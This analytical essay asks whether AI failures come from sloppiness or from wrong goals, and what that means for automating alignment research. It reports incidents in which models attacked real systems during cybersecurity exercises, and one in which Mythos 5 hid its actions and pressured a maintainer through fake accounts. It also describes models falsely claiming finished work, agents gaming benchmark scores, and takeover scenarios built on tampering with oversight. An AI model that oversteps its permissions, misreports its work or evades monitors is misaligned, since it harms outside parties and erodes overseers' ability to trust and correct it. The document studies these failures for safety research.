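Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and two models each give answers that scatter around 110 with a standard deviation of 20. Each model's mean squared error is 500, of which 400 (80%) comes from scatter that varies between attempts. The other 100 comes from a bias of 10 that both models share. Averaging 25 answers from each model removes almost all the scatter, but the result is still close to 110.

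Park and colleagues' data on repeated reviews show a similar mixture. They ran the same review five times on 50 pieces of reasoning with an omission. On average, a single run caught 28.4% of the omissions. If each run had an independent 28.4% chance of catching each omission, five runs would have caught 81% at least once, but they caught only 42%. The reviewer's verdicts on those often varied, as it caught them in about two thirds of runs. It missed the other 58% every time.

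Retries and extra reviewers thus mostly remove errors that vary, so the errors that get past every check tend to be more consistent than a model's errors in general. Someone who investigates a series of these failures may find that they are all in the same direction, even if the model had no goal of its own.

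## Telling error from the pursuit of a wrong goal

According to the error-elimination view, once models stop making sloppy errors, their remaining failures come from pursuing a wrong goal. Checking this against real cases means determining what caused each failure, and the finished work rarely shows the cause. An investigator can learn more from how the model behaves before and after the failure.

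Four questions help tell error from the pursuit of a wrong goal. The table gives the answers to expect for a careless model, one that will finish its task by any means, and a scheming one.

| Question | Careless | Finishes at any cost | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it admit the failure when asked? | Yes, if it can see the failure | Often, with excuses | Only if admitting it serves its goal |
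| Does the failure repeat across attempts? | Sometimes | Yes, where the proper way is hard or blocked | When it expects to get away with it |
| Does it respond to higher stakes? | It takes more care, if it can | It carries on | It may behave well until the stakes are high enough |
| Does it take steps to hide the failure? | No | If discovery would stop the task | Yes |

The middle column is a goal-directed failure, since finishing a task regardless of harm is a wrong goal, but it needs no hidden plan.

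None of the answers is decisive. Suppose that 5% of a model's unreported failures come from scheming, and that when asked about a failure, a careless model admits it 90% of the time and a scheming one 30% of the time. An admission then lowers the chance of scheming from 5% to just under 2%, while a denial raises it to 27%, so carelessness is still the more likely explanation even after a denial. A capable schemer could also pass all four tests by behaving well whenever it suspects an investigation.

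### Unfinished work and unmentioned flaws

In Greenblatt's unfinished refactoring, Opus 4.5 wrote new functions that the program never used, but it admitted this when he asked directly. He says in the Redwood Research essay that this was typical. When he asked whether the model had completed all its instructions, it usually said at once that it had not. He finds this only partly reassuring, because the model may in some sense have known all along that the work was unfinished.

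Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left large, loosely specified tasks incomplete. When Greenblatt told it to remove the old functions, it removed only some of them and again didn't mention the rest. He did not vary the stakes, but he made the instructions stricter by giving the model a checklist and letting it stop only after it had declared the task thoroughly complete. It sometimes declared this falsely, and it cited time limits that did not exist. Greenblatt would call a human colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest. For the model, a habit of stopping early and writing as if the work were done is a better explanation than a plan to hide its failures, because a model with such a plan would hardly confess at the first direct question.

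A flawed dataset is harder to classify. Greenblatt had AIs write questions that take several steps to answer, but the first version gave away one of the steps. For example, a question might ask where a novel's author was born but also name the author. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a tidy sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw immediately. The model may have been holding this back, or his question may have made it check for the first time. There was less doubt when another model set up some new computers and said only that the job was done, even though the setup script had reported errors.

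### Break-ins during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four far more serious failures, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of data belonging to a fictional target. They were told that they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had given it to them. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and then got into a real security company's database.

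Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, but this may not have been an honest mistake, because the model was able to recognise real systems. When Anthropic showed the evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly read the evidence that way only about 1% of the time after taking an action.

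Whether Mythos 5 admitted the risk depended on when Anthropic asked. In replays paused soon after the model had decided on the upload, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that the upload might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, almost none did. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time.

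Another of the four incidents shows why an investigator should look at more than one attempt. An internal research model broke into outside systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop is weak evidence of good judgement.

Stronger evidence that the target was real changed Mythos 5's statements more than its actions. At one decision point, such evidence raised the share of replays in which its output described the target as real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went outside the exercise in about 45% of them. Telling it outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real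 company with the same name as its fictional target, attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these incidents, and no goals beyond the exercise. It attributed them to recklessness and biased reasoning, which puts them mostly in the table's middle column. Two experiments suggest that the drive to finish was strong but easy to interrupt. When Anthropic gave the internal model explicit permission to abandon a broken task, the model always did so within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline. In the other experiment, a user message reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could touch. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. That looks more like losing track of an instruction than defying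 it, though the message may also have suggested that somebody was watching.

### The replays of the July attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a case that looks more like scheming. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of a similar exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

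This time the model tried to conceal what it had done. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity, according to *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, describes the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty. The deception helped the model with its exercise, so it is evidence of strategic deception for a short-term purpose, but not of a goal that would have outlasted the task.

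In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported on simulated replays of this run in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the summary to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

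After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. This result depends somewhat on the question, since just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

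Ignorance can't explain a gap like this. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. The model's mistakes were also one-sided. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though a human using such an assistant could have the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should sometimes produce errors in the other direction. A bias towards finishing the task would explain the pattern, but so would a strong initial assumption that everything in a test is artificial.

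The replays are limited as evidence because they really were simulations, so a model that said its target was simulated was right. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised simulations too often. As models get better at spotting tests, their response to apparent stakes will be weaker evidence of how they would respond to real ones.

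### Does overselling count as misalignment?

Sam Marks, who works at an AI company, replied to Greenblatt's essay in April 2026, before any of these incidents became public. He accepted its observations and said they had persuaded him that the problem was more common than he had thought. But he put "misaligned" in quotation marks, because many traditional uses of the word would not cover a model that makes only a superficial effort on hard-to-evaluate work.

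In Marks's view, current models did not pursue harmful goals across many situations, scheme against oversight, strategically cover up mistakes, try to influence the world beyond their assigned tasks, or study their training process in order to game it. He thought their overselling came from simple learned habits, which are easier to detect than a strategy and less likely to do serious harm. He argued that people who had expected those worse behaviours from models this capable should take their absence as good news. He also thought safety researchers were putting too much effort into studying scheming compared with scalable oversight.

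Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including that current models were very unlikely to be scheming. He was less sure about gaming, since some OpenAI models had reasoned about how to satisfy the grader, and he thought very rare cover-ups might go unnoticed. The absence of scheming did not reassure him much, because he had never expected scheming so early. He thinks he would have given models as capable as Mythos Preview only about a 2% chance of being schemers. He had also come to expect AI companies to handle the risk less competently than he once hoped.

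Marks and Greenblatt disagreed less about the models than about the meaning of "misaligned". Marks said that the problem Greenblatt described was serious and that current models were not aligned enough to automate alignment research. Overselling is misalignment if the word means failing to try to do what developers intend, but not if it means having a hidden long-term goal. Under the second definition, overselling counts as sloppiness in the sense used here.

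Other evidence from 2026 partly supports Marks's list. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed cases of four frontier models sabotaging research. But the July attack weakens the claim about cover-ups, because Mythos 5 disguised its earlier activity after being challenged. Even before that, Marks acknowledged, early versions of Mythos Preview had in rare cases taken steps to hide their mistakes, though he doubted that the released version still did.

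### Not trying, and trying but failing

In another comment on the essay, the cryptographer Wei Dai described two problems with handing alignment research over to AI. A model may try less hard to do the research well than to appear successful, or it may try hard and still make innocent mistakes because it isn't good enough at the problem. Dai thought the innocent mistakes could be more dangerous because they are harder to see. People can notice a lack of effort even on fairly easy tasks. If developers fix that, the model will seem well aligned, but its solutions to the hardest problems may still be wrong while looking right to both people and the model itself.

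The four tests would not reveal this. If the model in the opening example believed its faulty safety test was sound, it would have nothing to admit or hide. It might repeat the mistake on every attempt, and higher stakes would not improve its work because it was already doing its best.

Changing the stakes can, however, show that a model was not trying. A commenter who runs an AI security company said that much of the job is giving the model the impression that people can check every aspect of its work. If a model does better under that impression, it was already capable of better work. If it doesn't, it may lack the ability or may have seen through the pretence.

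More capability should help a model that tries to do a task and fails, at least until people give it harder problems. But it won't necessarily help a model that isn't trying to do the task, because a more capable model can also get better at making its work look successful.

### Would a sloppy system bungle a takeover?

One reader of Greenblatt's essay doubted that systems this careless could ever seize power. The reader argued that a takeover would require a large conspiracy among AI agents, and that no known conspiracy had succeeded with such careless participants. Elizabeth Holmes, for example, deceived people about her company's technology for years, but she failed because the product never worked. The reader asked why sloppiness would ruin safety research but not a complicated plan to take over the world.

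Greenblatt answered that he had much more capable systems in mind, such as ones that could run all the research and manufacturing for a robot army. He also thought the answer depended on why the systems were sloppy. If they lack ability, their own plans will suffer too, but if they do poor work because they are trying to achieve something else, they may be careful when their own aims are at stake. Another commenter compared the second case to a slave rebellion, since people who do careless work for a slaveholder may work much harder for their own freedom.

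A stronger reply is that seeking power gives clearer feedback than safety research does. People can see whether a robot army works, so developers can train AIs to build one, even if nobody can judge the same AIs' conceptual safety research. A system trying to gain power also learns quickly whether most of its steps have worked, because it either gets access to a computer or doesn't, whereas whoever writes a flawed alignment proposal gets no such signal. Mythos 5 spent most of its run failing to get an account on the software repository. Each failure was obvious, so it kept trying other ways and published the package after about 1,400 actions.

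This reply holds for steps that a system can try repeatedly without anyone stopping it. The reader's objection is more convincing when a mistake alerts the defenders. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team discovered the July incident after detecting unusual data transfers. An AI might also be unable to rehearse the final step of a takeover, so it would face much the same problem as people trying to align the first superintelligence. Sloppy AIs may therefore make failed attempts before a successful one. Those failures would give people time to respond, but only if people recognised them as more than accidents.

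### Why goal-directed failure may grow

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect more danger from wrong goals:

- **The goals may get worse.** More capable AIs will probably do more reasoning that people cannot read, and more of their ability will come from training on long tasks. Both make it more likely that they will strategically deceive their developers.
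- **People will give them more power.** AIs now do little high-stakes work, and people often check their output when mistakes would be costly. Much more capable systems will probably run on their own at a huge scale.
- **They will be better at causing harm.** Quietly sabotaging research, escaping a company's control and defeating human opposition all require considerable ability.

The essay also estimates the risk if a company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. For AIs that make AI research three times as fast, the risk would be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. It rises to about 5% for AIs that make research ten times as fast, and to 25% for those just capable enough to automate it completely. These are one forecaster's guesses, and the essay calls them very uncertain.

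They fit premise E4 of the error-elimination view, which holds that wrong goals do not fade as capability rises. Recent tests are less clear. In a simulated exercise based on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. By contrast, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Yet Astra had never overstepped its permissions in OpenAI's own test with difficult and impossible tasks, so good behaviour on one test may not carry over to another.

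Sloppiness could also develop into a wrong goal. Greenblatt calls the tendency he observed *apparent-success-seeking*, and believes that it now consists mostly of separate habits that paid off in training. An appendix to his essay, written mostly by the researcher Alex Mallen, explains how these habits could become more dangerous:

1. Companies train models on long real-world projects, which can reward them for keeping flaws hidden for longer.
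2. The models come to pursue the appearance of success over longer periods and across more kinds of work.
3. Oversight can expose their failures, so a sufficiently capable model has a reason to tamper with it. Taking control could be the most reliable way to keep looking successful.

Such a model might start out with no interest in power. Developers could train other AIs to report tampering, but according to the appendix, people might receive many alarms and still be unable to fix the problem.

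The second step is the most speculative. A model could go on pursuing only its current task, and Anthropic found no broader goal in its four incidents. But even a goal limited to the current task lasts as long as the task does. The runs in those incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. A model with the same motivation and a year-long assignment would pursue its goal for a year.

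### How both risks can rise together

Sloppy errors can persist even when models also fail by pursuing wrong goals. Two of the three reasons for expecting more danger from wrong goals also apply to accidental errors, since a careless system does more damage when it has wide powers and little supervision. A capable system can also do more harm by accident.

Sloppiness can make scheming more dangerous too. If a model does poor safety research, a company needs a more capable one to get the same amount of useful work, and the more capable model is more likely to scheme. An overlooked flaw in a safety test may then let a scheming model pass. Bad reasoning can also make a safeguard fail. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's arguments that its surroundings were simulated.

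Attempts to remove visible misbehaviour may make the problem worse. Greenblatt points out that companies prefer models that behave well for customers but may still reward cheating during training without noticing. Together, these pressures favour models that cheat in training and behave well elsewhere. Schemers would do this, but so would some models with no long-term goal.

The invented company described earlier had 12 undetected errors per 1,000 tasks with its older model and 56 with its newer one. Suppose all of these are careless, and that goal-directed failures rise from 0.1 to 4 per 1,000 tasks. Goal-directed failures are then 40 times as common, but still only 7% of all undetected failures. If each does 20 times as much damage as a careless error, their share of the damage rises from 14% to 59%. The error-elimination view would then be right that wrong goals had become the main danger,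 even though careless errors were causing more than four times as much damage as before.

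## When an undetected error is corrected later, and when it is not

Most mistakes that get past review do limited harm, because people find them when they use the work. For example, an employee notices the wrong pay, or a program crashes. The invented company's newer model left 56 undetected errors in every thousand tasks. People would find perhaps 50 of them within weeks and fix each in a few hours, so the danger would come from the other six. According to premise M5 of the moving-frontier view, errors in some important work are like those six, because the correct answer becomes known too late.

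An undetected error can be corrected later only if three conditions hold. Somebody has to notice a problem and be able to trace it to the error. This has to happen before people take a step they can't undo. The damage up to that point also has to be bearable.

| Error | Does it show itself? | In time? | At a bearable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payroll program pays people the wrong amount | Yes, employees complain | Yes | Yes |
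| The published proof of a true theorem has a gap | Only if someone rechecks it | Usually | Yes |
| A new training method makes a model worse | Yes, its test scores drop | Yes | Yes, the lab loses some computing time |
| A drug harms patients after twenty years | If doctors connect the harm to the drug | No | No |
| A safety test misses naturally learned misbehaviour | Perhaps only when the released model misbehaves | No | It depends on what the model can do |

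Slow correction is often good enough. The wrong proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem did little damage before AI agents found the mistake, because the theorem was true.

Some alignment failures have also met all three conditions. UK AISI discovered the July attack and reported no real-world harm. Newer Claude models did better in a simulation based on an earlier incident. Labs can keep learning this way as long as failures appear while people can still contain them.

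### Why a safety assessment may not get a second chance

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, doubt that this will continue. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess the next. The research feeds into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the lab deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor. They set aside deliberate sabotage, as well as the case where researchers know that they have found no solution. Their argument concerns honest mistakes, and runs roughly as follows:

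1. **The assessment depends on fuzzy judgements.** A lab can't safely let a dangerous model loose to see what it does. Researchers instead study proxies, such as honesty tests or small models trained to misbehave, and must judge how much the results reveal about the real model. People's judgement on such questions is often systematically wrong.
2. **Errors collect where reviewers are weak.** As in premise M3, training on human approval leaves the mistakes that people miss.
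3. **Some mistakes will be unfamiliar.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.
4. **The evidence is correlated.** Many studies may share a flaw, and a larger pile of AI-written research gives reviewers more hidden connections to miss.
5. **There is no safe feedback before deployment.** If the assessment is too optimistic, the lab may learn this only from a misaligned model that it has already released.

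The first four steps apply to human science to some degree. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They had time to correct the error because nobody's survival depended on the aether, so the argument depends mostly on the fifth step.

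The paper gives plausible reasons why AI mistakes could be harder to find than human ones, but it does not measure how much harder. The model failures it cites are mostly easy to catch. For example, in 29% of samples on impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished, but a tester who knows the task is impossible can see at once that the report is false.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains the fifth step as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Suppose a company wants to train an AI to make money. The company can start the AI on a virtual trading account, move it to a real one, and eventually let it try to raise the value of a whole company. Each stage gives more direct feedback but carries more risk, though developers could still learn from a failure at the last stage. Griffin, who wrote the note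 for colleagues at UK AISI, thinks alignment may have no such middle stages.

The break-ins of 2026 suggest that it has some, because developers learned from them while people could still stop the models. Whether those lessons apply to much more capable models depends partly on how gradually capabilities grow, which Griffin lists among the main disagreements.

### Five studies and one assumption

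The fourth step can mislead a lab even if the lab does each study well. Suppose five studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose all five studies rely on the same assumption, which is false 5% of the time, and every study is wrong whenever that assumption is false. All five are then wrong in at least 5% of cases, or at least 5,000 times as often as before. Each study can still have a 10% chance of being wrong, so a reviewer who estimated the reliability of each study separately would see no difference.

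The company could make a much worse decision as a result. Suppose it initially puts the chance that the model is scheming at 20%, and a model that isn't scheming always passes. If a scheming model passes all five studies once in 100,000 cases, five passes should lower the company's estimate to about 1 in 400,000. If a scheming model passes all five 5% of the time, the estimate should still be about 1 in 80.

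Adding fifty more studies that rely on the same assumption would not lower the 5%, but replacing the assumption in some of the studies would. If three studies rely on one assumption and two on another, and each assumption independently has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all five studies are wrong falls to about 0.26%.

This only works if researchers know which assumptions the studies share. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all depend on the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like people. That shared assumption is easy to see once someone points it out, but other links are harder to spot because the agents that write the papers share training data and the people who review them share biases. A link can also appear suddenly: if a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

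Choosing a few key papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but then the lab has to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues mention two other remedies. One is to use Bayesian networks, diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, as safety engineers already do. The other is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Developers could score the agent by how well a second agent predicts the original conclusions from those studies. People would have less to check, but they could still overlook an assumption that the whole body of research shares.

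### Carlsmith's case for automation

Carlsmith thinks labs have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, he sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- **Number-go-up** research has a precise score to improve, such as how well a model predicts text.
- **Normal science** relies on experiments or mathematics. People have to interpret the results, but they can test their interpretations against new data.
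- **Conceptual research** offers neither experiments nor proofs when someone has to judge it, so people can only think and argue about it. Philosophy is a typical example.

Carlsmith regards much alignment research as normal science with unusual advantages, because researchers can inspect a model's internals and repeat experiments at computer speed. He proposes automating this part first. Labs could then use large amounts of AI labour to develop ways of judging conceptual work, and automate the conceptual work next. He is aiming for AI that matches the best human researchers, so people would not have to start by judging superhuman work.

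Several of his proposed experiments use answers that researchers know but the judges do not. Physicists from other fields could try to reproduce recent results in string theory with the help of an AI that has never seen those results. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance let people detect them. They could also run more experiments on whether training on easier problems carries over to harder ones.

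He is also somewhat reassured that companies have a commercial need for good evaluation in almost everything they want to automate. But he thinks developers can start again after a model's bad work ruins a training run, whereas they may not get another try if it puts a critical flaw in a safety case.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how much difficult judgement is needed before the second stage. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone must combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of this themselves to reach AI that matches top researchers. Bowkis and colleagues find difficult judgements even in work that looks routine. An agent that tests a model for misbehaviour has to decide what to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the results. If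 many of those decisions are wrong and nobody notices, the errors will enter the evidence before labs have the tools to find them.

So far, models choose between safety proposals little better than chance, so the second stage still looks distant. The first is well under way.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one alignment failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, spend about 30 minutes training a small open model on one chip, and share the result with the other four. Each method's score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if the method failed to improve any one of them. The rules disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general ability, and a monitor rejected any that used benchmark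 data or copied answers from a stronger model.

For each failure, the researchers hid one additional benchmark from the agents. On all ten, the agents' top method did better than no training. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. That comparison favors the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150.

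Claude Sonnet 5 also trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence than an improvement on a hidden test.

An earlier Anthropic experiment comes closer to Carlsmith's second stage. Nine agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker one's labels, which is a small version of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisor. On one dataset of chat responses, the agents closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct labels, for about $18,000. They could measure their progress because the correct labels existed.

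These results show that AI can already do useful alignment research when it has good measures to optimise. They don't show what happens when it has none, because failures with benchmarks are not a random sample. Someone has already noticed them, described them and worked out how to score them. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous failures may be new in the most capable models, or may have seemed too minor in weaker ones for anyone to build a benchmark.

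The researchers' own results also show that the choice of measures matters. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Fixing one failure can also make another worse, so when agents worked on all ten together, the researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them. This rule could not exclude methods that worsened a failure nobody measures.

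Slow feedback is another limit. The agents could try many ideas because each training run took about half an hour. Some failures may appear only after days of independent work, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then progress more slowly than capability.

The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Opus 4.8 confirmed the cheating by other copies of itself, so the count could be too low if it overlooks some kinds of cheating. The researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

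Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict unknown failures. It would learn from past generations of models, using what developers knew about one model to predict what went wrong with the next. Mistakes that people discovered too late for one model would then help protect its successors. But the training data would include only failures that somebody eventually discovered.

### Better models, higher stakes

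Even steady progress on alignment may not be enough if people use AI for more and riskier work. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, illustrates this by graphing his intuitions as of March 2026. The first graph shows AI capabilities growing exponentially. The second shows alignment improving, but more slowly than the rising stakes require. The third shows little scheming or collusion, which Barak considers perhaps the best news in AI safety because it lets developers use models to monitor other models. The fourth shows governments and institutions failing to prepare.

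Both trends in the second graph can be true at once. A model that makes errors in 1% of 1,000 tasks makes 10 errors. If a better model has a tenth of that error rate but does a hundred times as many tasks, it makes 100 errors. If each error also does twice as much damage, total harm rises twentyfold. To keep the number of errors at 10, the error rate would have to fall a hundredfold.

Using a model more helps people discover its mistakes. A visible fault that affects one task in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 tasks, but is almost certain to appear in 100,000. Developers can then fix it for everyone. More use doesn't help with faults that stay hidden, or with a single decision to release a dangerous model. A hundredfold increase in AI work may also replace human work that contained more errors, in which case total harm could fall.

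Barak's graphs have no real data, so they can't show how large the gap is. The third graph also predates the July attack, which Mythos 5 tried to conceal.

Barak disagrees with people who argue that models are already aligned well enough to take over alignment research and finish the job. He expects progress to take repeated experiments and much more computing power, rather than one clever idea that an AI could supply, and he expects companies to keep using AI in riskier settings in the meantime. He too is relying on later correction, but he worries that the stakes will rise faster than errors can be corrected.

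### Does sloppy work harm safety research more?

Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, argues that sloppy AI labour probably harms safety work more than capability work, because labs can test capability improvements more easily than safety ideas. Demski gives much the same reason. Mallen adds that an AI that tries to do well only where someone might look could fill safety research and strategy with work that looks good but lacks substance.

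An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a careful AI produces 60 sound ideas in every 100, and a sloppy one produces 20. In capability research, experiments pick out the sound ideas, so the lab gets 60 from the careful AI and 20 from the sloppy one. In safety research, suppose reviewers accept 90% of sound proposals and 60% of unsound ones:

| | Careful AI | Sloppy AI |
|---|---|---|
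| Sound proposals accepted | 54 | 18 |
| Unsound proposals accepted | 24 | 48 |
| Unsound share of accepted proposals | 31% | 73% |

Both fields lose two thirds of their good ideas when the AI is sloppy. But safety research also takes on twice as many bad ones, and later researchers may build on them.

The example assumes that experiments reliably identify good capability ideas. Greenblatt defends something close to this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. He says developers can train AIs on small versions of real research tasks, such as making a tiny model learn faster. Partial progress is easy to see, he argues, and separate improvements usually add up. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objects that it takes longer to show that important new ideas are valuable. His example is scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with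 its size and training data. Greenblatt replies that machine learning depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does, though he agrees that AIs still lack good researchers' judgement about which experiments to try.

Parts of capability research are hard to check. Carlsmith notes, for example, that a model could flatter its developers with a bad plan for building more powerful AI. Safety research also has parts that are easy to check, as Chen and colleagues showed. The harm is unequal because the two fields differ in how much of their work is hard to check, so safety researchers can reduce the difference by finding better measures.

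In April 2026 Greenblatt wrote in a Redwood Research essay that overselling and similar behaviour probably did only modestly more harm to safety work than to capability work. He expected the gap to grow as companies fixed the problems that customers cared about most. He saw a clearer difference in effort, as models barely seemed to try on conceptual work that was very hard to check. These are one researcher's impressions. A better test would give the same models safety and capability problems of similar difficulty, with answers that researchers already know, and compare how much of the bad work gets past reviewers.

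Even if sloppiness harms safety research more than capability research, removing it could have drawbacks. Mallen points out that sloppy AI may also slow capability research, which would give people more time to do the safety work themselves. That time could be worth more than the lost AI help if most progress on safety comes from people. The skills an AI needs for good work on confusing, hard-to-check problems may also let it dramatically accelerate AI development, so a lab that got reliable safety research from its models might have less time to use it.
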